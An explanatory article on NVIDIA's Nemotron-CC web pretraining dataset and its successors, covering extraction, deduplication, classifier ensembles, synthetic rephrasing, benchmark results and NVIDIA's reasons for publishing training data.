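# Nemotron-CC and NVIDIA's Open Training Datasets

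## Why training data is scarce and why NVIDIA publishes it

Nemotron is a family of language models from NVIDIA, the American chip maker. The company publishes the models' trained parameters and, more unusually, much of their training text. Its best-known dataset, Nemotron-CC, appeared in late 2024 and holds 6.3 trillion tokens of English text made from Common Crawl, a non-profit's public archive of web pages. A token is the unit of text a language model reads, on average a little shorter than an English word.

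A language model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the actual next token, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. A later stage, post-training, trains the model to follow instructions, reason, use tools and refuse harmful requests.

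Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on 15 trillion tokens, and Google trained Gemma 2 27B on 13 trillion. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) uses these examples to show how much text a pretraining dataset now has to supply. The total number of tokens a model sees in training, counting repeats, is its token horizon. Web crawls are the largest source of text for horizons that long.

### From web page to training text

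Common Crawl has collected web pages since 2007 and publishes them in periodic snapshots. According to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), that month's snapshot holds 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, about 360 tebibytes uncompressed. Only 0.7 billion of the addresses were new, so successive snapshots overlap heavily. The snapshots are also not getting bigger. Common Crawl reported 2.61 billion pages for October 2025 and 2.16 billion for October 2026.

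*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) extracted the text of everything Common Crawl had gathered before 2023 and got 200 billion documents, or 240 trillion tokens, sixteen times as many as Llama 3.1 was trained on. Cleaning removes most of this text.

The first step is to extract the text from the HTML, which also contains menus, cookie notices and scripts. Common Crawl supplies a text version of each page, but Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, found that it kept too much boilerplate. Li and colleagues compared Common Crawl's text with the output of two dedicated extraction programs, resiliparse and trafilatura, by training identical models of 1.4 billion parameters on each. They scored the models on 22 tasks, on a scale where random guessing earns 0 and a perfect model 100. The model trained on Common Crawl's text scored 20.7, compared with 24.1 for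 resiliparse and 24.5 for trafilatura. An experiment like this, which changes one part of a method and holds the rest fixed, is called an ablation, and most of what is known about training data comes from ablations on small models.

Penedo and colleagues also ran a small, fast text classifier over every page and kept those with an English score of at least 0.65. They used a blocklist to remove adult sites and applied heuristic filters, which are hand-written rules for discarding pages, such as those with many repeated lines. After this filtering, about 36 trillion tokens remained from 96 snapshots.

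The next step is deduplication. Exact deduplication removes identical text, and fuzzy deduplication removes near copies, such as one press release on a hundred news sites. The usual fuzzy method, MinHash, cuts each page into overlapping runs of five words, turns each run into a number with a hash function, and keeps only the smallest number. The chance that two pages have the same smallest number equals the fraction of their combined runs that they share. Penedo and colleagues repeated this with 112 hash functions, in 14 groups of 8, and counted two pages as duplicates if all 8 numbers agreed in any one group. If the pages share a fraction s of their combined runs, the chance of a match is 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴, which is about 5% for pages that share half their runs, 77% for three quarters and nearly 100% for nine tenths.

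How widely the method was applied mattered more than its settings. Penedo and colleagues first deduplicated all 96 snapshots against one another, working back from the newest, which left 4 trillion tokens. Models trained on the result were hardly better than models trained on text that had not been deduplicated. A test on one 2013 snapshot suggested why. Deduplication had kept about a tenth of that snapshot, some 31 billion tokens, and a model trained on the kept pages did worse than one trained on the removed pages. The kept pages contained more advertisements and lists of keywords. They were the pages that no later crawl had picked up again, and good pages tend to stay online. The team then deduplicated each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens and gave better scores, although a page present in forty snapshots could now appear forty times.

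More heuristic filters follow, each removing text to improve quality. A rule from C4, an older dataset, deletes every line that lacks a closing punctuation mark. It gave the largest single gain on one benchmark but deleted around 30% of all tokens. C4's other rules together did better than the punctuation rule alone and removed only about 7%, so Penedo and colleagues preferred those. Their finished dataset, FineWeb, holds 15 trillion tokens.

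### FineWeb-Edu and DCLM

The two leading open English datasets of 2024 also used a quality classifier, a small trained model that scores how useful a page is likely to be. For FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues trained a classifier to rate educational value and kept only the highly rated part of FineWeb. This removed more than 90% of the text, leaving 1.3 trillion of the original 15 trillion tokens.

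Li and colleagues built the other dataset, DCLM (DataComp for Language Models), after comparing several kinds of filter under the same conditions. Asking a language model whether a page was helpful scored 28.6 on the 22 tasks. Ranking pages by how other sites link to them scored 26.1, below the 27.5 of the unfiltered baseline. A simple word-based classifier scored highest, at 30.2. The choice of text used to train it as examples of good writing mattered most. These examples were instructions with answers, and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in plain terms. In larger runs, with models of 6.9 billion parameters, this version scored 41.0, compared with 35.7 for one that used Wikipedia as its example of good writing.

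Li and colleagues kept the best-scoring 10% of documents because looser cut-offs scored lower (39.8 for the top 15% and 38.7 for the top 20%). This left 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6% of the original 240 trillion. The familiar statement that DCLM discards 90% refers only to this last step.

The method worked very well at the lengths tested. A model of 7 billion parameters trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, mostly DCLM, reached 64% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Llama 3 8B reached 66% with 6.6 times the computation. But the runs in which the strict cut-off did best used only 138 billion tokens, so few that hardly anyone would run out of text.

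### The limit on repetition

Both datasets contain less unique text than their size suggests. FineWeb-Edu is drawn from FineWeb, which was deduplicated one snapshot at a time, and Li and colleagues deduplicated DCLM in separate slices, so copies in different snapshots or slices survived. Su and colleagues estimated that fuzzy deduplication across each whole dataset would leave 1.0 trillion unique tokens in DCLM and 0.2 trillion in FineWeb-Edu. A 15-trillion-token training run on DCLM alone would therefore go through essentially the same text fifteen times.

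How bad is that? Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained some 400 models to find out what repeated text is worth. A few passes cost almost nothing. A model of 8.7 billion parameters that went four times over 44 billion tokens finished with a loss (its prediction error on unseen text) only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion different tokens once. After four passes the returns began to fall, and beyond about sixteen they fell very fast. The team fitted a formula to the decline:

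D′ = U + U · R\* · (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R the number of repeats after the first pass, and D′ the amount of fresh text that would have done the same good. R\* is a constant, which they estimated at about 15. However long the run, D′ can never exceed sixteen times U. Putting in the estimates of unique tokens gives this:

| Dataset | Total tokens | Unique tokens | Passes in a 15T-token run | Equivalent fresh tokens |
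|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.3T | 0.2T | 75 | 3.2T |
| DCLM | 3.8T | 1.0T | 15 | 10.1T |

By this estimate, a long run on DCLM wastes about a third of its training, which is a substantial but tolerable loss. FineWeb-Edu is unsuitable for a run of that length, and the 3.2 trillion estimate is probably too high, since Muennighoff and colleagues found that their formula overestimated results for models that made 44 passes over their data.

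The figures are also rough in other ways. The largest runs behind the formula stopped at 900 billion tokens, so applying it to 15 trillion is a long extrapolation. Those runs repeated all their text equally often, whereas in a web dataset one page may have hundreds of near copies and another none. Developers also train on text from other sources. Su and colleagues normally draw 73% of their training mix from Common Crawl, which would reduce the number of passes over DCLM to eleven, still well above four.

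Developers can stretch a limited supply of training data. Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding Python code could double the effective amount of data, even when they tested only on ordinary language. For Nemotron-CC, NVIDIA discarded less of the web and had a language model rewrite part of what remained.

Newer datasets have overtaken FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, though both have held up well. In August 2025, *OPEN-SCI-REF 0.01* (Nezhurina, Franke et al., 2025) compared eight open datasets and ranked DCLM second and FineWeb-Edu third, behind a high-quality subset of Nemotron-CC. The most complete open release today is probably the 22-trillion-token corpus behind *K2-Horizon* (2026), a model family from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. Language models wrote about 10 trillion of those tokens. Newer filtering also does better in direct tests. Darwin-CC, introduced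 in *Data Darwinism Part II* (2026), beat DCLM by an average of 1.71 points across 18 benchmarks, using 3-billion-parameter models trained on 500 billion tokens.

### Why a chip maker gives data away

NVIDIA gave a public-spirited reason for releasing Nemotron-CC. Leading models such as Llama had trained on 15 trillion tokens, but outsiders knew little about what those tokens were, and *Announcing Nemotron-CC* says the dataset "aims to remedy this". The complaint was fair. Penedo and colleagues wrote that developers often treat their curation methods as trade secrets, and Li and colleagues noted that the documentation for Llama, Mistral and Gemma describes the data coarsely at best. Nemotron-CC remedies this only indirectly, by giving other developers a substitute of comparable size without disclosing anything about what Meta used.

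In a January 2026 conversation with the researcher Nathan Lambert, Bryan Catanzaro, NVIDIA's vice president of applied deep learning research, said Nemotron "is actually a business decision," not charity. Lambert published the conversation in Interconnects as *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro*. Nemotron's first purpose is to help NVIDIA decide what hardware to build. Years of chip engineering depend on questions such as how many digits of precision a model's arithmetic needs, or whether future models will activate only a fraction of their parameters at a time. NVIDIA can't just ask its customers, because the answers are expensive to find and the customers guard them closely. Kari Briski, also of NVIDIA, made the same case to Big Technology, adding that training models at scale also informs the design of storage and networking.

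That is a good reason to train models but not to publish them, let alone their data, since NVIDIA would learn just as much from models it kept private. Publishing serves what Catanzaro called the second job, supporting everyone else who builds AI. NVIDIA sells to nearly all of them, so its market grows when theirs does.

Lambert was blunter about the commercial motive, arguing that companies like NVIDIA are the only kind with an obvious business model for open models. He said NVIDIA needs open research to run well on CUDA, its programming platform, because research done on its chips keeps it ahead of rivals such as AMD. Catanzaro replied that NVIDIA was not trying to prevent competition, but did call the company "very self-interested in staying engaged with the community". His example somewhat supports Lambert's view. In 2006 NVIDIA's chief scientist visited Berkeley to give researchers the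 new CUDA platform. Catanzaro, then a graduate student there, switched to it after fifteen minutes' work made part of his program about two hundred times faster. He said similar outreach led to AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the deep learning boom on NVIDIA hardware.

On NVIDIA's podcast in 2025, Catanzaro said that improvements between versions of the Nemotron pretraining data had made pretraining four times faster, though he gave no details of how NVIDIA measured this. His colleague Jonathan Cohen said that customers get the benefit of a faster chip by buying it, but NVIDIA can't package a better mix of training text in the same way. He argued that NVIDIA can deliver it only by publishing it and explaining how it works. However, data that makes training cheaper could reduce demand for the chips NVIDIA sells. NVIDIA is betting that people will spend the savings on better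 models, or that cheaper training will bring in new customers.

Some of those customers also want to know what went into a model before they rely on it. NVIDIA's *Nemotron’s Open Secret* says the releases let developers reproduce and audit the company's work. Cohen gave the example of a company whose policies rule out part of the training data, which could remove that part and train its own version of the model.

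Publishing training data lets anyone search it for their own work, a risk that publishing only model weights largely avoids. Lambert said that releasing pretraining data exposes any company to legal risk, and that for years researchers had only two or three good open datasets to choose from. Catanzaro agreed that releasing data takes some courage, but suggested that NVIDIA can be bolder than most because it makes its money from systems, while many other developers make theirs from the model itself. Even so, NVIDIA had been "a little gun-shy" about such releases until its view of openness changed during 2025.

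## How Nemotron-CC was built and what the tests showed

Su and colleagues built Nemotron-CC from 99 Common Crawl snapshots dating from 2013 to July 2024. They wanted a dataset that would train a model as well as DCLM but support training runs several times longer. So they discarded less of the crawled text at the start, sorted the rest with several quality classifiers, and had a language model rewrite the best and worst pages.

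### Extraction and filtering

The first gain came from the choice of program to extract text from HTML. On 13 snapshots, after the usual filtering and deduplication, jusText yielded 1,380 billion tokens and Trafilatura 994 billion. jusText also yielded more high-quality tokens, 104 billion compared with 80 billion, counting as high-quality those in pages that FineWeb-Edu's classifier scored 3 or more out of 5.

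The team selected English text with two language-identification programs, setting the minimum English score at 0.3, where FineWeb had required 0.65. They then ran fuzzy deduplication across all the snapshots at once and removed long identical passages within smaller slices of the data. The FineWeb team had got poor results from deduplicating all snapshots together, and Su and colleagues published no separate test of this choice. They later sorted the data by quality, which probably limits any damage because developers can leave out low-scoring text.

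Next come the heuristic filters, along with a filter that discards text unlike Wikipedia and books. These removed 18% of the high-quality tokens. A rule about punctuation or line length can't distinguish a useful table from a navigation menu, so on pages that a classifier already rates highly it may do more harm than good. The team trained four models of 8 billion parameters to find out:

| Web text used | MMLU | Average of eight other tasks |
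|---|---|---|
| Trafilatura, filters on everything | 55.4 | 60.6 |
| jusText, filters on everything | 54.1 | 60.9 |
| jusText, no filters | 55.5 | 60.3 |
| jusText, filters on all but high-quality text | 57.5 | 60.6 |

The last option scored highest on MMLU, and the final pipeline uses it. Scores on the other tasks hardly changed, however, and Su and colleagues reported no repeat runs, understandably, since one run takes about 40 hours on 1,024 NVIDIA H100 chips. The safest reading is that exempting good pages from the filters keeps a lot of text without making models worse, though it is less certain that it makes them better.

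### Three classifiers and twenty buckets

FineWeb-Edu and DCLM each relied on one classifier, but Su and colleagues used three. To build two of them, they had two large language models, Mistral 8x22B and Nemotron-4 340B, grade the educational value of the same 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5, then trained a separate small model to predict each set of grades. The third was DCLM's own classifier. They left out FineWeb-Edu's classifier for licensing reasons, because it was trained on grades from Meta's Llama 3.

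Each classifier ranks all the pages, and the pipeline divides each ranking into 20 equal bands, numbered 0 to 19, with the top 5% in band 19. A page's final quality bucket is the highest of its three band numbers. For example, a page in bands 7, 12 and 19 counts as high quality, even though two of the three classifiers rated it as ordinary. Averaging the band numbers would have given 12.7, near the middle of the range.

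The more the classifiers disagree, the more documents this puts in bucket 19. The bucket would hold 5% of documents if all three picked the same pages, and about 14% (1 − 0.95³) if their choices were independent. In the finished dataset it holds 12.6% of tokens, which suggests that the rankings overlap very little at the top, though tokens and documents are not quite the same measure.

In a direct comparison on one 2021 snapshot, FineWeb-Edu's classifier and DCLM's together rated 11.4 million documents as high quality, but only 10.1% of these got a high rating from both. FineWeb-Edu's classifier favored sites such as Britannica and online dictionaries, while DCLM's picked more from LiveJournal, IMDb and fan fiction. Only one of the two classifiers is in Nemotron-CC's final ensemble, so the comparison supports combining classifiers in general more than it supports that particular combination.

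The team then tested the actual ensemble on 13 snapshots. With a looser cut-off than the final one, it labeled 25% of the text as high quality, compared with 9%, 11% and 14% for its three members. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the ensemble's selection averaged 59.4 on nine tasks, and one trained on DCLM's selection averaged 58.4. The lead comes from the DCLM model's oddly low score of 33.9 on Social IQA. Guessing would score 33 on this three-choice test, and three of the five models compared scored about 46. On the other eight tasks, the DCLM model was slightly ahead, by 61.5 to 61.1. So the ensemble finds more than twice as much text as DCLM at about the same quality, and long training runs need that extra text.

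A high bucket number shows only that some classifier liked a page. To see what the buckets were worth in training, Su and colleagues took a model that had already read 900 billion tokens and trained copies of it on 50 billion more, drawing 34% of that text from a single bucket. Bucket 19 did far better than the rest, and buckets 12 to 18 barely differed. The results guided the grouping into five levels:

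| Quality level | Buckets | Billion tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 19 | 553 | 12.6% |
| Medium-high | 18 | 504 | 11.5% |
| Medium | 12–17 | 2,023 | 46.2% |
| Medium-low | 7–11 | 894 | 20.4% |
| Low | 0–6 | 402 | 9.2% |

"Quality" here therefore means usefulness for a particular set of benchmarks. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), researchers at Apple selected pages by their similarity to benchmark questions. They matched DCLM's scores with about half the computation, although models trained this way lost some of their broader abilities. They also found that the best filter loosened as training runs grew, from keeping the top 3% of text at 10²⁰ arithmetic operations to the top 30% at 10²³. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10²³ operations, so this trend supports NVIDIA's decision to keep more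 text.

### Rewriting the best and worst pages

The team had two reasons for synthetic rephrasing. Low-quality pages contain errors and clutter that a rewrite can remove. High-quality pages are too few, and a rewritten page gives the model the same facts in new words instead of an exact repeat. Su and colleagues used Mistral NeMo 12B, a mid-sized open model, with five prompts. They applied one to the 403 billion tokens of low-quality text and all five to 451 billion tokens of high-quality text:

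| Prompt | What the model has to write | Source | Output (billion tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia style | A paraphrase in encyclopedic English | Low | 336.3 |
| Wikipedia style | The same | High | 372.9 |
| Diverse QA pairs | Up to eight questions of various kinds, with answers | High | 499.5 |
| Distill | A condensed version that keeps technical terms and reasoning | High | 157.6 |
| Extract knowledge | A textbook-like passage that skips uninformative content | High | 303.6 |
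| Knowledge list | A list of facts, figures and key concepts | High | 203.2 |

NVIDIA initially skipped the middle quality levels because it lacked time and computing power, but it later extended the prompts to medium-high-quality text, as *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes.

The model tended to oversimplify long texts, so the pipeline first cuts each page into segments. The segment limit ranges from 512 tokens for the Wikipedia style to 2,000 for Distill, including the prompt. After generation, the pipeline deletes unfinished or very short outputs and strips stock openings such as "Here is a paraphrased version". It adds question-and-answer pairs to the end of the segment they came from, so the 499.5 billion tokens of QA text probably include a good deal of the original wording.

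Here is an invented passage in two of the forms:

| Form | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Our water is hard, so the kettle furs up with limescale, which is mostly calcium carbonate. I fill it with equal parts white vinegar and water, leave it for an hour and rinse it twice. That usually shifts the lot. |
| Wikipedia style | Hard water deposits limescale, a substance consisting mainly of calcium carbonate, inside kettles. Soaking the kettle for one hour in equal parts white vinegar and water, followed by two rinses, removes the deposit. |
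| Diverse QA pairs | (The original passage, then:) Question: What is the main component of limescale? Answer: Calcium carbonate. Question: Should you rinse the kettle before or after soaking it? Answer: After. |

The full dataset has 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 4.4 trillion are deduplicated web text and 1.9 trillion came from the rewriting. For shorter training runs, the team also defined Nemotron-CC-HQ, a high-quality subset of 1.1 trillion tokens. It combines the top-scoring web pages with the QA text and leaves out the other four kinds of rewrite.

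### Comparisons with DCLM and Llama

For the main comparison, Su and colleagues trained a separate 8-billion-parameter model for each dataset, using 1 trillion tokens each time. The dataset under test supplied 73% of the tokens. The other 27% was a mix of books, patents, papers, code, conversations and Wikipedia that stayed the same in every run.

| Dataset | MMLU | Average of ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
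| FineWeb-Edu | 42.9 | 53.2 |
| DCLM | 53.4 | 57.0 |
| Nemotron-CC, full | 53.0 | 57.8 |
| Nemotron-CC-HQ | 59.0 | 60.1 |

The subset's 5.6-point lead over DCLM on MMLU is large, but its 3.1-point lead on the average depends heavily on one test, CommonsenseQA, where it scored 55.8 and DCLM 44.1. *RePro* (Yu and Xiong, 2025), a study of rephrasing methods, excluded that test from its evaluation as too unstable. Without it, the subset still leads clearly, by 2.1 points. Researchers still use the subset. For *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a comparison of model architectures, the researchers trained all 64 models on it because the 7-point spread between datasets was larger than the architectural effect they wanted to measure.

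The full Nemotron-CC dataset only matched DCLM. Its advantage is that it has four times as many unique tokens, but this training run is too short to measure their benefit. The run draws 730 billion tokens from the web dataset, fewer than the 1 trillion unique tokens in DCLM, so training on DCLM would require little repetition.

For a longer test, the team trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens and compared it with Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had trained on the same number of tokens. NVIDIA's model scored 70.3 on MMLU and Llama scored 65.3. Averaged over ten tasks, NVIDIA's model scored 64.7 and Llama 64.2, with nearly all of that gap coming from MMLU. Llama was ahead on six of the ten tasks.

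This comparison does not isolate the effect of the dataset. Nemotron-CC supplied only 7.2 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens. The team used web text of medium quality and above for the first 9 trillion tokens, then switched to only high-quality web text for the last 6 trillion and cut web text's share of the mix from 59% to 31%. Meta's data, architecture and training settings also differed. The run shows that a developer can build a competitive model around Nemotron-CC. To show that the extra unique text was responsible, the team would have needed a second 15-trillion-token run with DCLM in place of Nemotron-CC, which they did not report.

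### Does rephrasing help?

Su and colleagues tested the rewriting with two more pairs of 1-trillion-token runs. Adding rewritten versions of low-quality pages raised the average from 52.5 to 54.0 but lowered MMLU from 48.2 to 47.1. The team suggested that the rewriting may have introduced misinformation. In the other pair, one model trained on its high-quality pages eight times, while the other trained on them four times, with rewrites replacing the remaining four passes. The rewrites raised the average from 55.8 to 56.7 and MMLU from 53.4 to 53.6. These gains are small, and the second is measured against a model that repeated text well past the four passes that do almost no harm.

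The most detailed outside test of the prompts came in April 2026. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, half of them high-scoring FineWeb pages and half rewrites of such pages. They kept everything fixed except the prompt and scored the models on 12 benchmarks:

| Training text | Score |
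|---|---|
| High-scoring FineWeb pages alone | 11.82 |
| With Extract knowledge | 11.81 |
| With Knowledge list | 13.11 |
| With Wikipedia style | 13.14 |
| With Distill | 13.17 |
| DCLM alone | 13.77 |
| With Diverse QA pairs | 14.58 |

Niklaus and colleagues stressed that only the QA prompt beat DCLM, but four of the five prompts improved on the FineWeb pages they were used to rewrite. The exception was the "extract knowledge" prompt, which produced about 300 billion tokens of Nemotron-CC. The QA prompt's first place also supports NVIDIA's choice of QA text for the high-quality subset.

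The QA prompt may have done well partly because its output resembles the tests. Its largest gain over DCLM was on SQuAD v2, which asks questions about a passage, as the QA text does. Across the other eleven benchmarks, the QA and DCLM models both average 10.6. The QA model did worse than DCLM on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test everyday common sense. Niklaus and colleagues themselves warned against mistaking data that matches the benchmarks' format for better data.

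DatologyAI, which sells data curation, tested NVIDIA's rewrites of high-quality pages in *BeyondWeb* (2025). An 8-billion-parameter model trained for 180 billion tokens on RedPajama, a lightly filtered web dataset, averaged 56.6 on 14 benchmarks. Replacing 40% of the text with NVIDIA's rewrites raised the average to 61.1, and DatologyAI's own synthetic data raised it to 63.7. DatologyAI has a commercial interest in its own data scoring higher, but no interest in overstating NVIDIA's result. Some of NVIDIA's 4.5-point gain comes from page selection rather than rewriting, because the rewrites were based on carefully selected pages and RedPajama was not.

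The evidence on rewriting poor pages is more mixed. Yu and Xiong tested the Wikipedia-style method, from which NVIDIA took its low-quality prompt, on moderately filtered web text. They compared training on an equal mix of the best rewrites and good original text with training on the good text alone, repeated about four times. The rewrites helped slightly at 400 million parameters (a score of 19.5 against 19.0), made almost no difference at 1.4 billion (28.3 against 28.6) and hurt at 2.8 billion (34.0 against 35.4). Yu and Xiong were promoting their own method, which scored 36.7 at the largest size, and their rewriting model was smaller and older than NVIDIA's, but the trend is still discouraging for plain Wikipedia-style paraphrase.

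Other kinds of rewriting have done better. *Recycling the Web* (2025) used a 70-billion-parameter model to reason about each page and then improve it. Training on good web text plus these rewrites matched training on twice as much good web text. Niklaus and colleagues rewrote FineWeb's worst pages as tutorials and mixed them with its best pages, which scored 12.99, against 11.82 for the best pages alone. Tutorials made from the best pages scored 14.30. DatologyAI also got better results from rewriting good pages, which scored 49.2, against 48.6 for rewritten poor pages. Unaltered poor pages scored 45.6. Rewriting can apparently make poor text useful, although changing only its style may not be enough.

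Models also need ordinary text alongside the rewrites. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained over 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters. Models trained only on rephrased text learned no faster than those trained on web text, but models trained on a mix with one third rephrased text reached the same prediction error 5 to 10 times faster on larger data budgets. The best share of rephrased text settled at around 30%, the same as in the full Nemotron-CC. Their baseline was unfiltered Common Crawl, so the speed-up would probably be smaller over a filtered dataset like DCLM. Niklaus and colleagues, who used benchmark scores and more structured formats, found that a share of 60% to 80% was best.

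The studies agree that using a larger rewriting model rarely improves results. Kang and colleagues found 8 billion parameters better than 3 billion, but 70 billion no better than 8 billion. DatologyAI saw little gain beyond 3 billion. Using a prompt that turns pages into math problems, Niklaus and colleagues scored 15.31 with a 1-billion-parameter model and 14.76 with a 27-billion-parameter one. NVIDIA could probably have rewritten the same text using a smaller model with much less compute.

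### Factual errors and contamination

All these studies judge rewritten text by how well models trained on it perform, which is a poor test of whether the text is true. When Niklaus and colleagues had small models write math problems, SmolLM2's equations were correct 57% of the time and Qwen 3's were correct 79% of the time. Yet across four prompts, models trained on SmolLM2's text scored higher, 16.55 to 14.49, apparently because its writing was more varied.

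Su and colleagues did not check their rewrites for factual accuracy or faithfulness to the source, which they list as a limitation. The prompts tell the model to add nothing, but it may not always comply. In *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026), researchers building a medical dataset had a language model compare 501 rewrites with their sources, then reviewed by hand every case it flagged for invented facts. Most of the flagged cases did contain invented facts. When a source was thin or garbled, the rewriting model could produce a fluent but fictitious clinical story. It also turned cautious statements into confident ones, and in one case reversed the meaning of a prescribing guideline. The encyclopedic rewrite in the kettle example above also makes a statement more confident, though harmlessly, by dropping the word "usually".

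Rewriting also risks leaving out information. Yu and Xiong checked 30,000 rewrites for the key points of the original. Their system, which they trained to be faithful, preserved 95% of the points and omitted up to 92% fewer than methods that, like NVIDIA's, rely on a prompt alone. These results come from medical text and other rewriting models, so they may not reflect the error rate in Nemotron-CC, but checking a few hundred of its passages would take little work compared with generating 1.9 trillion tokens.

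Su and colleagues did not remove benchmark questions from the dataset either, although such contamination can inflate scores. They argued that researchers disagree about how to remove it, that the makers of DCLM and FineWeb-Edu had not done so, and that DCLM's MMLU score had risen after decontamination. Niklaus and colleagues later searched 5 billion tokens of NVIDIA's rewrites of high-quality pages for runs of ten words in common with their benchmarks. They found 312 affected documents per billion tokens, compared with 365 in DCLM and 841 in high-scoring FineWeb pages. Copied questions in the rewrites are therefore unlikely to explain Nemotron-CC's lead over DCLM. However, a search for matching words misses questions that the rewriting model has paraphrased, and this one did not cover the 4.4 trillion tokens of original web text.

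## What NVIDIA has released since 2025

NVIDIA followed Nemotron-CC with a series of other datasets, usually publishing each one alongside a model trained on it. These are the main ones:

| Date | Dataset | Size | Content | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2025 | Nemotron-CC-v2 | 5.9T tokens | English web text, rewrites, translated questions and answers | Nemotron Nano 2 |
| Aug 2025 | Nemotron-CC-Math-v1 | 133B tokens | Web pages containing math | Nemotron Nano 2 |
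| Dec 2025 | Nemotron-CC-v2.1 | 2.5T tokens | Newer web text, more rewrites, pages translated into English | Nemotron 3 Nano |
| Dec 2025 | Nemotron-CC-Code-v1 | 428B tokens | Web pages containing code | Nemotron 3 Nano |
| From Dec 2025 | Nemotron-Post-Training-v3 | Growing collection | Post-training data | Nemotron 3 family |
| June 2026 | Nemotron-Pretraining-Code-v3 | 173B tokens | Code from GitHub | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
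| June 2026 | Nemotron-Pretraining-Legal-v1 | 4.3B tokens | Legal texts and questions | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
| June 2026 | Nemotron-Pretraining-Specialized-v1.2 | Over 35B tokens | Generated questions and answers | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
| Aug 2026 | Nemotron-RL-Agentic-Terminal-Pivot | – | Tasks for coding agents | Nemotron 3.5 Lightning |
| Sept 2026 | Nemotron-Math-Proofs-v3 | 414,890 examples and 9,597 problems | Olympiad-style proofs | Two math versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra |

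On December 1, 2026, NVIDIA announced that Nemotron 4 Super would arrive in early 2027, built partly with data from the Nemotron Coalition, a group of partner companies. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *英伟达发布Nemotron 4 Super开源模型*, named Mistral, Perplexity, Databricks and CrowdStrike among the partners and listed two further versions, Ultra and Lightning. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models* (2026), NVIDIA was working on a Nemotron 4 model nearly twice the size of the 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra. In mid-December 2026, NVIDIA plans to release Nemotron 3.5 Decision, a small model that routes requests and makes other quick choices.

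### More web text, and a method for equations

NVIDIA's August 2025 release, described in *Nemotron-Pre-Training-Dataset-v1 Release*, contains 6.6 trillion tokens, 5.9 trillion of them in Nemotron-CC-v2. Nemotron-CC-v2 adds eight Common Crawl snapshots from 2024 and 2025 but has less original web text than the first Nemotron-CC (3.4 trillion tokens, down from 4.4 trillion). This is probably because NVIDIA dropped the two lowest quality levels, which it had stopped using in training. The other three levels held 3.1 trillion tokens in the first version, so the new snapshots would account for the remaining 0.3 trillion.

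Language models generated the other 2.5 trillion tokens. NVIDIA switched its rewriting to Qwen3-30B-A3B, an Alibaba model with 30 billion parameters that uses only about 3 billion for each token, but the older Mistral NeMo generated nearly two thirds of the synthetic text in the release.

About 558 billion of the synthetic tokens are question-and-answer text translated into 15 languages. NVIDIA had a reliable quality classifier only for English, and translating text that had already passed the English classifiers avoids the need for one in other languages. But the translations keep the subject matter of English-language websites, so a model trained on them gets practice in German or Thai but learns little of what only German or Thai pages contain.

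Pages with equations needed a different extraction method. Equations appear on websites in several formats, including LaTeX (the typesetting notation mathematicians use), special markup, and raised or lowered characters. A program built to extract prose may delete an equation as clutter, or keep the characters but lose their arrangement, so that x² becomes x2.

For Nemotron-CC-Math, NVIDIA instead opened each page in Lynx, a text-only browser from the early 1990s. Lynx follows the page's layout, so symbols, indentation and line breaks mostly stay in place, but so do menus and links. Phi-4, a language model from Microsoft, then removed this boilerplate and converted all equations to LaTeX, so the notation is consistent across pages. Because Phi-4 writes out the cleaned page, the method takes far more computation than ordinary extraction, and the model could occasionally copy a formula wrongly.

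The method produced 133 billion tokens. NVIDIA graded the pages and offers those with the top two grades, 52 billion tokens, as a separate subset. It also had Phi-4 rewrite that subset, which added 73 billion tokens. According to NVIDIA, the dataset beat all earlier math datasets on math benchmarks and improved scores on code. The improvement on code is plausible, since program listings on web pages depend on layout just as equations do.

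### Translated pages and code

In December 2025 NVIDIA applied the same method to programming pages. A fast pattern-matching filter picked out pages containing code, Lynx and Phi-4 processed them, and a classifier discarded those with little code left. The resulting dataset, Nemotron-CC-Code, has 428 billion tokens.

The larger December release was Nemotron-CC-v2.1. Of its 2.5 trillion tokens, 2.1 trillion came from applying the five rewriting prompts to medium-high-quality pages in 110 snapshots, according to *Nemotron 3 Nano*. The first Nemotron-CC had 0.5 trillion tokens of such pages, so NVIDIA now gets roughly four tokens of new text from each original one. The rewritten tokens are probably worth much less than 2.1 trillion tokens of unseen web text, since rewriting high-quality pages had brought only a small gain in the earlier test.

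NVIDIA also looked for good pages in other languages. It took Chinese, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Polish, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish documents from three snapshots and translated them into English with Qwen3-30B-A3B. It then scored the translations with the usual ensemble of classifiers and kept those in the top two quality levels.

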